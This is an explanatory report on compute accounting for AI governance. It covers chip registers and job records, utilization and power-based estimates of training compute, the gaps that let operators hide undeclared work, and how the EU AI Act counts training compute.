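# How complete can records of AI computing be? Accounting for and monitoring the chips and jobs behind training and inference

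## What compute accounting is and what a complete record would contain

Compute accounting is the practice of estimating how much computing a set of AI chips could do and did do, and checking how much of that total the declared work explains. "Compute" means computing power or an amount of computing. Governments and researchers are interested in it because developing the most capable AI systems, and running them for large numbers of users, takes thousands of specialised chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet formally peer reviewed, compares chips with the other things an AI developer needs. Datasets and algorithms take up hardly any physical space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and, in large numbers, bulky, so an inspector can account for them with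 less intrusion into unrelated activities.

### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server holds several accelerators, a cluster is many servers connected by fast links, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. A chip-hour is one accelerator available or active for one hour. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. An accelerator can perform many or few FLOP in an hour, depending on how busy the software keeps it.

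In training, software runs data through a model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In inference, the model answers a user's request and the weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning combines the two. The model produces answers by inference, a scoring procedure grades them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of such a run is therefore inference, although the run's purpose is training.

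*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could contribute to AI regulation, divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. It places reinforcement learning under enhancement, the refinement of an already trained model with a smaller dataset. A year later, Baker and colleagues thought that data that models generate through inference might become an increasingly large part of training. They considered a simple division into training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they had in mind.

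### The chip register and the job record

An account of a cluster is based on two records. A chip register lists each accelerator's identity, owner and location. The number of chips multiplied by the hours they were available gives an upper limit on the work. A job record shows which chips ran which work, for whom, and the start and end times. Baker and colleagues ask for the same separation, with one declaration about who owns large clusters and another about how they are used. They do not think it is strictly necessary to declare every chip, but they expect a register of individual chips to make checking easier.

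Some records reveal much more than others. A declaration of ownership reveals the location and size of data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. In their scheme, a declaration of use would include model weights, training code, training data and users' data. These are an AI company's core secrets, so the scheme relies on technology that would let a verifier (whoever checks the account) run tests on them without taking copies. A government will probably obtain a chip register sooner than a job record that detailed.

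### Correctness and completeness

The standard for both records comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' declarations about their nuclear material, and IAEA (2013) describes a right and an obligation to verify the "correctness and completeness" of those declarations. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. The agency therefore seeks assurance that nobody diverts material from declared activities and that there are no undeclared activities.

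Completeness is harder to verify than correctness. In another text, the IAEA recalled that its inspectors historically began with the correctness of a state's first report, and it held that nobody can deal effectively with completeness without the state's close cooperation. The same reason applies to computing: an inspector can check an entry by going to look at what it describes, but has no entry to start from when something has been left out.

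Baker and colleagues took the agency's pair of terms and reworked it until the parts, taken together, would logically establish that all large-scale computing follows the rules. Their scheme has three places to look:

- declared work, which has to be what the operator claims it is (and has to comply with whatever rule applies, a question beyond accounting);
- undeclared work on clusters that the verifier knows about;
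- clusters or chips that the verifier does not know about, whether inside a known data centre or somewhere else entirely.

If the declared work is compliant and there is no undeclared work, all the work is compliant. This logic is sound, but it makes the scheme only about as strong as its weakest check, since an operator with something to hide will choose the place where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could also split a violation between known and hidden chips, keep each part too small to count as large-scale, and combine the results. They propose leaving a margin by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the threshold that matters overall.

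### Four ways an account can fail

A hypothetical cluster has 64 accelerators, eight to a server. Over a 30-day month, its register lists 64 chips with 720 hours each, or 46,080 chip-hours. The job record has three entries.

| Chips | Tenant | Declared work | Period | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | AI company | Training a language model | Days 1–30 | 23,040 |
| 33–56 | AI company | Chat service (inference) | Days 1–30 | 17,280 |
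| 57–64 | University group | Weather simulation | Days 1–30 | 5,760 |

The entries add up to 46,080, exactly what the register allows. In real clusters, the two totals never match exactly, because chips break down and sit idle, but even an exact match proves little.

The register may be missing some chips. Suppose the room contains a ninth server that nobody entered. Its eight accelerators supply 5,760 chip-hours a month, a ninth of the true total of 51,840, but the account still balances because those chips appear in neither record.

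A record may be missing a period of time. If the logging software fails from day 11 to day 15 of the training job, 3,840 chip-hours have no entry. The gap can be found by comparing the register, which shows 46,080 chip-hours, with the job record, which explains only 42,240. The difference is unaccounted compute, meaning available chip time, or operations, that verified declarations do not explain. The operator can close the gap by writing "idle" or "maintenance" for those five days, but the verifier then has to find out whether the machines were really unused.

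A job's label may be false even when the record has the correct chips, tenant, hours and total. For example, the university's eight chips may be refining a language model in a job labeled as a weather simulation. The label alone would not be suspicious, because scientific and graphics work does sometimes run on accelerators, as Heim and colleagues note.

An amount in the record may be wrong. Assume that each chip has a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and that the declared training run takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the software reaches 20% of the peak rate, 32 chips need the whole month. If it reaches 40%, they finish in 15 days. An operator who has the faster software but declares the slower speed can use 11,520 chip-hours for something else, more than in any of the other cases. An operator may also report too few FLOP in order to keep a training run below a legal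 reporting threshold.

Only the missing period affects the total. The ninth server is a small example of the hidden hardware that Baker and colleagues worry about. The false label and the inflated running time are incorrect statements about declared work, but the inflated running time also leaves time for undeclared work on known chips. A failure of correctness can therefore cause a failure of completeness, and a verifier who tests the two separately may miss the connection.

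### Work that runs without a break

This is easier when a job has a beginning and an end, as a three-week training run does. An inference service is a less natural unit for a record because it may run for months under a single entry.

The chat service in the example shows how an accurate entry can go out of date even when nobody lies and no job starts or stops. On day 1 the operator correctly records 24 chips, one model and one purpose. On day 12 engineers replace the model with a newer one. From day 15 onwards, during the eight quiet hours of each night, the same chips produce answers for the reinforcement learning of the next model. At the end of the month the total number of chip-hours is still correct, but 3,072 of them are training work recorded as chat service.

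Billing data may not fix this. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies bill on-demand machines in units of seconds to hours, but reserved machines in units of days to months. A customer who reserves a cluster for a quarter may appear as only one line in the accounts. Heim and colleagues also illustrate how one group of accelerators could carry out a single large training run, several small ones, or the deployment of a finished model. The quantity of computing alone would not distinguish these cases, so the verifier needs workload classification, which means inferring from measurements what kind of work a chip is doing.

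A complete job record for continuous work would therefore need a new entry whenever the model, the purpose, the tenant or the set of chips changes. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a change. Engineers may update a service often, and if every small correction counted as a new model, the record would soon be too long to use. If no updates counted, the replacement on day 12 would be missing from it.

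### Who has to trust whom

How much a record must contain depends on who might be deceiving whom. The three parties that matter are the operator who runs the machines, the tenant who rents them, and the verifier who checks the record.

The mildest case is an operator that keeps records of its customers, because the operator owns the chips and the meters and the possible deceiver is the customer. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies, talked to providers, and found that companies already record which hardware each customer rents and for how many hours. The researchers consider this information very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake. Providers also collect power use and network traffic for each cluster, and some collect the activity of individual accelerators. A customer could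 reshape its workload to make these measurements misleading, but this would probably slow the workload down. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code and data, by design, so they know less about what the customer did with the chips than about which chips it had and for how long.

The next case is a regulator who relies on the operator's report. This works best when the operator has no stake in keeping the tenant's secrets, but several leading AI companies run their own data centres or have close ties with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, so that a company cannot escape them by not counting itself as a customer. This would close a legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on its own work, without an independent check. The regulator also has to trace models that a tenant trains in stages with several providers. No single operator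 can do this, because even a flawless record covers only that operator's part. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing available to a customer as well as the total, since a high rate can reveal such a tenant before the total at any one provider does.

The hardest case is a state checking a rival state, because the operator, chip maker and government may all be working together. Baker and colleagues even suggest that the verifier should measure a chip's peak performance independently, since the manufacturer might have agreed to misstate it. In this case, a list of jobs and hours is of little use by itself. The operator would have to keep enough data, including intermediate results, for the verifier to rerun samples of the work and compare the outcomes. Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually verify each other's large-scale computing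 with confidence, but many of the devices and methods they describe do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

### How the term became stricter

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used "compute accounting" to mean carefully measuring the computing used in a single project. They complained that developers had no standard way to report the computing behind a result, and they asked one or more AI laboratories to measure one project in great detail as a trial. They did not call for such reporting everywhere, and they left open who should see the reports. They did, however, touch on the term's later meaning, a comparison of the computing available with the computing declared. They suggested that an auditor might notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reported for the project under audit, and so discover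 unreported activities.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, modeled compute accounting on financial bookkeeping. It argued that large companies and cloud providers already tracked their use of computing, but each in its own way, without shared standards like the accounting principles that make different firms' books comparable. It listed benefits including better budgeting, measuring carbon emissions, and overseeing risky models.

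Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they "introduce" the term compute accounting, which they formally defined as an estimate of how much computing a customer consumes on a particular cluster. This changed the unit of accounting from the project to the customer. A customer's total is useful even when nobody knows what the customer was running, because no single job can have used more than that total.

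Baker and colleagues, including Brundage and Heim, noted in 2025 that they were using the term in a different sense. In their sense, the verifier estimates total compute and then checks that verified declarations account for a high fraction of it. Ideally the fraction would be 100%, but they accept less because measurements of large clusters have margins of error. A small undeclared project could fit within those margins, so they claim only that such accounting could rule out large ones, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months.

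## Setting declared work against available chip time

To check whether declarations explain most of a cluster's computing, a verifier has to express declared work and available computing in the same unit. Declared AI work is usually measured in operations, because model size and the amount of data largely determine how many operations training needs. Available computing is measured in chip-hours. Converting between them requires knowing how many useful operations a chip completes in an hour. That rate differs between jobs and between operators, and it causes most of the uncertainty in compute accounting.

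Baker and colleagues nonetheless consider chips the best thing to count because, unlike datasets or algorithms, they are both specialised and bulky. Skilled staff are harder to hide than files, but many people can acquire the skills. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, though an operator could make this less noticeable by spreading its chips across many sites.

Chips are also easier to account for than datasets or algorithms, which many projects can use at the same time without using them up. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations in an hour, and those used by one job are unavailable to another. Without this limit, there would be no fixed total to compare declared work against.

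### Peak rate, utilization and repeated work

A chip's peak rate limits how much work it can do in an hour. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates this rate for NVIDIA's H100 from the chip's design. The H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. For numbers stored in 16 bits, this gives a peak of 9.894 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, or about 3.56 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per chip-hour. The peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, so a verifier also has to know which number format the operator used.

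Real jobs stay well below the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) measures how close a job comes:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP the model needs per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, give the usual approximation for training a standard language model:

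FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights. Each parameter requires about two operations in the forward pass, when the model processes the data, and four in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The other term covers attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. It depends on the number of layers (L), the attention heads per layer (H), the size of each head (Q) and the length of the text (T). Not all developers count operations the same way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the core of the attention calculation, which made up about 2% of the total in that model's main training stage.

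MFU counts every necessary operation once, but chips often perform some of them twice. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software often throws them away and calculates them again. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes this repeated work. If a forward pass takes F operations and a backward pass 2F, the model needs 3F. With full recomputation the chips perform 4F, and HFU is a third higher than MFU. Pedersen and colleagues found that the reported MFU of a video-generation model was 26%, while counters on the chips showed 34%. When the engineers included recomputation in the formula, the reported figure rose to 33%.

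Engineers can choose how much a job recomputes. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) recomputed only a small part of the activations when training a trillion-parameter model. Their MFU, 56.3%, was almost the same as their HFU, 57.0%. Each training step took 71 seconds, compared with 94 seconds under full recomputation.

Two operators can therefore train the same model on the same data and perform very different numbers of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The extra 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> may be recomputation or an undeclared second job, and the number declared for the training run is true in either case.

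### Three methods

Baker and colleagues describe three methods for comparing declared work with available chip time. All three assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work, for example by rerunning samples of it.

| Method | Total to explain | What declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assumed efficiency | Active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU) |
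| B. Power | Hardware operations, estimated from measurements such as power draw | Declared model operations × permitted hardware operations per model operation |
| C. Physical signature | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose measurements match verified work |

Active chip-hours are fairly easy to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter on the supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect it. The verifier can combine signatures with either of the other methods. For training, however, the cautious assumptions behind A and B conflict. Under A, the verifier assumes that the operator trains as fast as it can, and under the strictest form of B, that the operator never recomputes anything, but the fastest way to train often involves some recomputation.

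### Assuming how efficient the operator is

Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days. That gives 72 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at peak throughput. The company declares 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training, and the verifier confirms it. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 50%, each chip-hour should yield 1.78 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The declared work then accounts for 50.6 million chip-hours, or 70% of the total. The remaining 21.4 million chip-hours could have been used for another 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the same efficiency.

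The company may have done nothing wrong. If its MFU is 35.1%, the declared training takes the whole month. At 35%, the training would need 72.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than are available. A second company with the same chips and the same declaration may have better software and reach 50%. It would then finish the declared training in 21 days and have nearly nine days left for other work. Both companies submit the same figures, so the verifier's conclusion about them depends entirely on the MFU it assumes.

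| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Share of total | Chip-hours left | FLOP they could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 72.2 million | 100% | none | none |
| 40% | 63.2 million | 88% | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 50% | 50.6 million | 70% | 21.4 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 60% | 42.1 million | 59% | 29.9 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

If the verifier assumes an MFU of 35%, it clears both companies and misses all of the dishonest one's hidden work. At 50%, it finds the hidden work but also accuses the honest company. At 40%, it leaves 12% of the honest company's chip-hours unexplained and still misses about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of the dishonest company's work. In general, if the verifier assumes an MFU of m, an honest operator with a true MFU of h can't explain a share of 1 − h/m of its chip-hours. An operator that can reach a higher MFU, a, can hide up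 to (a − m) times the cluster's peak capacity without leaving a gap. In this cluster, each percentage point by which the verifier underestimates MFU lets an operator hide up to 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a month.

Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high MFU, so that nobody gains unexplained computing by being more efficient than the verifier expected. They note that training commonly reaches about 50%. More recent measurements suggest that many honest operators would fail a check based on that figure. Pedersen and colleagues found an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks on a group of large NVIDIA in-house clusters, where they considered 35–50% healthy. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pretraining (the main stage of training) when it ran steadily, 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included, and 13.7% for a later stage with long texts. An honest operator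 running at 20% but judged against 50% would explain only 40% of its chip-hours. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the other 60% could supply 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the operator's entire honest output.

The same problem affects simpler estimates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips by their peak rate, active time and utilization. Where nobody has measured the operations directly, one option is to use a default utilization. If the default were 40%, a customer whose real utilization was 20% would appear to have done twice as much work as it did. If the default were too low, a customer that had crossed a legal threshold might appear to be below it.

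Baker and colleagues propose replacing the general guess with a specific one. The verifier could look at the MFU that others have achieved with similar models and clusters, or use a model of the hardware to calculate what a well-run job should reach. If honest operators still fall short, the verifier could help them improve their software, and the operators could pay for this out of their savings. The researchers acknowledge that between rival states this help would have the drawback of handing over technology. They also suggest monitoring physical signatures, since an operator who finds a way to exceed the expected MFU may well change its pattern of power use.

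These calculations take the declared number of operations as given, but operators get that wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54.27% and seemed to be among the best in the fleet. Hardware counters showed 25.58%. The software had used a formula for a different model design, which overstated the operations about threefold. With the right formula, the MFU was 18.45%. An overstatement like this makes the declared work explain too many chip-hours. If the 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the example were really 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the declared work would explain 23% of the month instead of 70%, and an innocent mistake would have made almost half of the cluster's time look explained when it wasn't.

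An operator could also inflate the figure on purpose. Baker and colleagues mention that it might declare the same work twice or submit code containing calculations it never performed. It might also declare inference whose answers it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. The verifier can search for duplicates, inspect the code and ask for intermediate results. The researchers expect code inspection to be the hardest of these.

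### Estimating operations from power

The power method avoids the assumption about efficiency. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier who knows how much power the chips drew, and how many operations they get out of a joule, can estimate how many they performed:

hardware operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The integral sums the result over the period. A slow but honest operator does better here than under an assumed MFU, because the method does not count waiting time as lost operations. The verifier then has to decide how many hardware operations each declared operation may explain, and the recomputation gap matters for that decision.

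With full recomputation, the hardware performs 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for the 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> declared in the example. If the verifier allows no recomputation, a quarter of that work is unexplained even when the operator is honest. If it allows everyone a third extra, an operator who recomputes as little as Korthikanti and colleagues did could hide about 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of work. Baker and colleagues propose requiring operators to keep to the ratio, and warn that banning all recomputation would make training much less efficient.

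A limit slightly above one may be less of a burden than that. Korthikanti and colleagues found that the job with little recomputation was also faster than the one with full recomputation. But by their formula the ratio is about 1 + s/6h, where s is the length of the text and h is the width of the model's layers, so a limit that suits short texts may be too tight for long ones.

Padding is another reason honest operators would fail a limit of exactly one. Chips multiply large tables of numbers in blocks of fixed size, and when a table does not fill its last block, the software pads it with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. For large tables with convenient dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues measured 2–3% extra operations on average and up to about 9%. Baker and colleagues expect the power method to suit inference, where HFU equals MFU by default because there is no backward pass to recompute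 for. Padding also affects inference, but the resulting error is small compared with the recomputation gap.

Converting power to operations is the more serious difficulty. Energy per operation depends on the number format and clock speed, and to a lesser degree on the values being multiplied. Moving data to and from memory uses power without adding operations. Chips also lose some power whenever they are switched on, and their performance varies with temperature.

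Enskat and Wiesner tested how closely power follows useful work in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. For each type, they fitted a straight line to predict power from MFU, with an average error of around 10%. When they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples processed together), the error fell to around 1%. Each run used a single chip and was done by cooperative experimenters who knew every setting. A verifier would have to learn the settings from the operator, and if the operator stated the wrong number format, the resulting error would be in the same direction on every chip and so would not average out.

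Power draw stopped tracking computation when chips spent most of their time moving data. On NVIDIA's A100, training with one example at a time used 0.4% of the peak rate and drew 189 watts. With 128 examples at a time, the chip used 28.1% and drew 307 watts, so it did about 70 times as much useful work for only 1.6 times the power. Enskat and Wiesner did not test inference, but they note that a language model generating text one token at a time is limited by memory in the same way. The power method may therefore be weakest for inference, where recomputation is not a problem.

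Baker and colleagues expect that a measurement will often fit several possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. An operator could exploit this to underreport its work. In their example, one server could have done either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares that the first ran A and the second ran B, for a total of 200 FLOP, when in fact the first ran B and the second ran A, for a total of 400. They propose accepting only combinations that use the machines efficiently, which an honest operator would have reason to choose anyway.

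They also suggest modelling energy use separately for each kind of workload and measuring individual chips, so that the readings exclude fans and other equipment. Measuring each chip might mean fitting thousands of devices between the chips and their power supplies. It is uncertain how much these measures would help. Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026) calculated that a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, and 0.059 times with the most restrictions on the operator. In the example cluster, 0.059 times declared capacity would still be about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a month.

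### Matching physical signatures

With the signature method, the verifier learns what a verified workload looks like from outside, for instance how its power use and network traffic rise and fall. It then counts the chip-hours that match, without converting anything into operations. An honest operator with slow software can still account for its chip-hours, because slow work has a signature too. In the example, a company whose training ran at 35% could explain all 72 million chip-hours if its measurements matched the declared job throughout.

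The verifier can obtain the expected signature by running the declared work on similar chips that it trusts, or the operator can derive the signature from a model of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more practical route, in which an inspector would briefly see the code while the operator ran its usual approved workloads, and would record the measurements at the same time. Afterwards the inspector would need only the measurements, and would look at the code again when the measurements changed. This works better for a service that stays the same for months than for one that engineers alter every week, because each substantial change would require another look at secret code.

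A matching signature does not establish how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that an operator could do the declared work in fewer chip-hours and use the rest for something else, while keeping the signature the same. They propose studying whether this attack is feasible and, if so, looking for further measurements or restrictions that would defeat it.

The quality of the reference measurements also matters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined a monitor that learned from examples of declared work. When the examples were incomplete, or included some training by mistake, the monitor could stop detecting hidden training without raising any alarm about the declared work, so a verifier would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try the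 less demanding task of looking for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use. This could flag a false label but would not account for every chip-hour.

### Arguing that too little is left over

No method is likely to explain everything. In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting, the operator only needs to show that the unverified operations or chip-hours are too few for a violation. This saves both sides a great deal of work, because neither has to find out whether a particular chip was idle, broken or waiting for a restart, as long as the total of such hours is small enough.

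*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stricter variant in which a developer proves that it has not trained a model above some size. The developer shows that none of its verified workloads contributed to such a model, and that their FLOP add up to the total capacity of its data centres. If capacity means the chips' peak rate, no operator could pass. The honest company in the example used its chips every hour of the month and still reached only 35% of their peak. The sum therefore has to use chip-hours or a realistic rate, and the second option again requires deciding what rate is realistic.

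Suppose a rule forbids undeclared training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the same cluster leaves 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unexplained each month. After one month, the unexplained compute is too small for a violation, so the company passes. After three months, it totals 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the company fails, even if it was honest all along. A verifier who reset the total every month would avoid this false alarm but could not rule out a hidden run that took three months. The verifier therefore has to add up leftover hours for as long as a training run might last.

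The chip hours left over after declared work also have to be added up across sites. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let separate clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips work together on one large run. Ten sites could each pass the test alone even though their combined leftover hours were enough for a violation.

A high percentage can be misleading in a large cluster. If better methods raised the explained share to 95%, 3.6 million chip-hours a month would remain unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running day and night. Over several months that would count as large-scale use, so what Baker and colleagues want to rule out could still go undetected in an account that is 95% complete. Reducing the gap to the equivalent of 1,000 chips would require explaining 99% of chip-hours, whereas 90% would be enough in a cluster of 10,000 chips. A fixed percentage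 for all operators would therefore be too lenient for the largest of them.

The result also depends on the number format the hidden work uses. The figure of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP assumes 16-bit numbers. If an operator could use 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the same chip-hours would allow 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The smallest violation that matters may also shrink. Scher and Thiergart focus on very large pretraining runs, but they expect algorithmic progress to make dangerous training possible with less computing, and think much of the danger may eventually come from inference or from further training of existing models. If the limit in the example fell from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the company could not pass for even one month.

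Scher and Thiergart distinguish evidence of what chips did from evidence of what they could not have done. The second kind reduces the leftover hours without requiring better measurements. If an operator puts chips in groups of, say, 128 and restricts the connections between groups, the chips can still serve text to users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Recomputation then doesn't matter, because the argument does not depend on how many operations the chips performed. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips were in such groups, 28.8 million chip-hours would remain to be explained. At the same true and assumed MFU, the possible hidden work would fall from 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scher and Thiergart caution that advances in distributed training may make the restriction ineffective, and that it could interfere with permitted services that handle images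 or video. The restriction also would not help enforce a rule about inference.

### What nuclear inspectors can measure again

Nuclear material accounting uses a similar balance. A facility's operator adds the material received during a period to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a physical count at the end. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because scales are imperfect and some material remains in pipes and equipment.

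If the difference is suspicious, inspectors can recheck the material. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by establishing the facility's physical inventory again. This is slow and expensive, but it can correct an earlier weighing error in the books because the material is usually still there to weigh again.

A chip-hour leaves behind no physical stock that a verifier can measure later. The verifier can count the chips again, test their peak rate, and repeat part of a declared job to see how fast it runs. In the example, such a test might show that the company's software reaches only 35%, which would remove the reason for suspicion. If the software reached 50%, the test would confirm that 21.4 million chip-hours were available for other work, but it would not show whether the company used them or what for. To find that out, the verifier would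 have to rely on whatever logs, meter readings and stored results the company had kept from that month.

Baker and colleagues write that a verifier with an ambiguous result could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, or demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could require the operator to switch chips off during the investigation. This would stop an ongoing violation, but it would not recover measurements that nobody made. Diverted nuclear material remains a physical object that inspectors may find later, while a hidden training run produces a file of model weights, which takes up as little space as the datasets and algorithms that are so difficult to count.

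## What laws and company disclosures put on record

All three methods of compute accounting start from a declaration of work, and operators have little reason to write one unless someone requires it. Some laws oblige a company to tell an authority how much computing a model took. Others use the amount only to determine which companies must do something else, such as publish a safety plan, and don't require anyone to submit the figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) favours using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A filter can work with rough figures, because even a poor estimate correctly classifies a model that is far above or below the threshold. Compute accounting needs better figures, because any error in them changes the amount of computing left unexplained.

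### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report compute for some general-purpose models. Under the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, one that could spread widely through the European market and society. The company that puts such a model on the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

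In *Guidelines on the Scope of Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Commission (2025) expects the company's notice to state its compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how the company arrived at it. Companies should make the estimate before the main pretraining run begins, since they allocate chips well in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, because later training can push the total above the threshold.

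A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at an MFU of 35%, like the honest company's in the earlier example, performs 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day and would pass the threshold in a little over three days. Under the guidelines, the duty to notify arises at that point, not on a monthly or quarterly schedule. It falls on the company that offers the model, whoever runs the data centre. The notice need not list chips or jobs, so it cannot replace a chip register or a job record.

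The European Commission can request information, evaluate a model, demand changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under its timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. None of these powers provides for routine checks of meters or job logs. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

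### What counts as training compute

The European Commission lets companies estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the hardware formula, N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H their peak rate and U their average utilization. In the other formula, which suits large language models of a standard design, P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Companies may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and should document their assumptions.

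The general rule is to include all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then draw some finer lines.

| Counts towards the total | Can be left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computing that updates the parameters | Recomputing activations to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
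| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Evaluations, safety tests and failed experiments |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the computing a model uses to produce answers for its own reinforcement learning should count, even though producing them is inference.

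These choices make sense for measuring what went into one model, but they leave out much of a cluster's work. Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s uses 60% of its chip-hours on a final model, 10% on failed experiments, 5% on scoring models and evaluations, and 25% on serving customers. Its notice would comply with every rule while covering only the 60%. A verifier who compared the notice with the chip register would find 28.8 million of the month's 72 million chip-hours unexplained.

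The way distillation is counted could leave out an entire training run. A company might train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The smaller model's total does not have to include the larger one's training. The larger model may not appear in a notice of its own either, since companies must notify when they place a model on the market.

The 30% margin is wide for an account of computing use, though it matters little for a model far from the threshold. A company that estimates 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and so sends no notice, may have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>. For a model reported at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the margin is 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 50 days' work for the cluster in the example. The Commission justifies the margin on the grounds that precise estimates are difficult, for instance before training has finished. A company that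 included full recomputation by mistake would still be within the margin, because recomputation would make up 25% of the reported figure.

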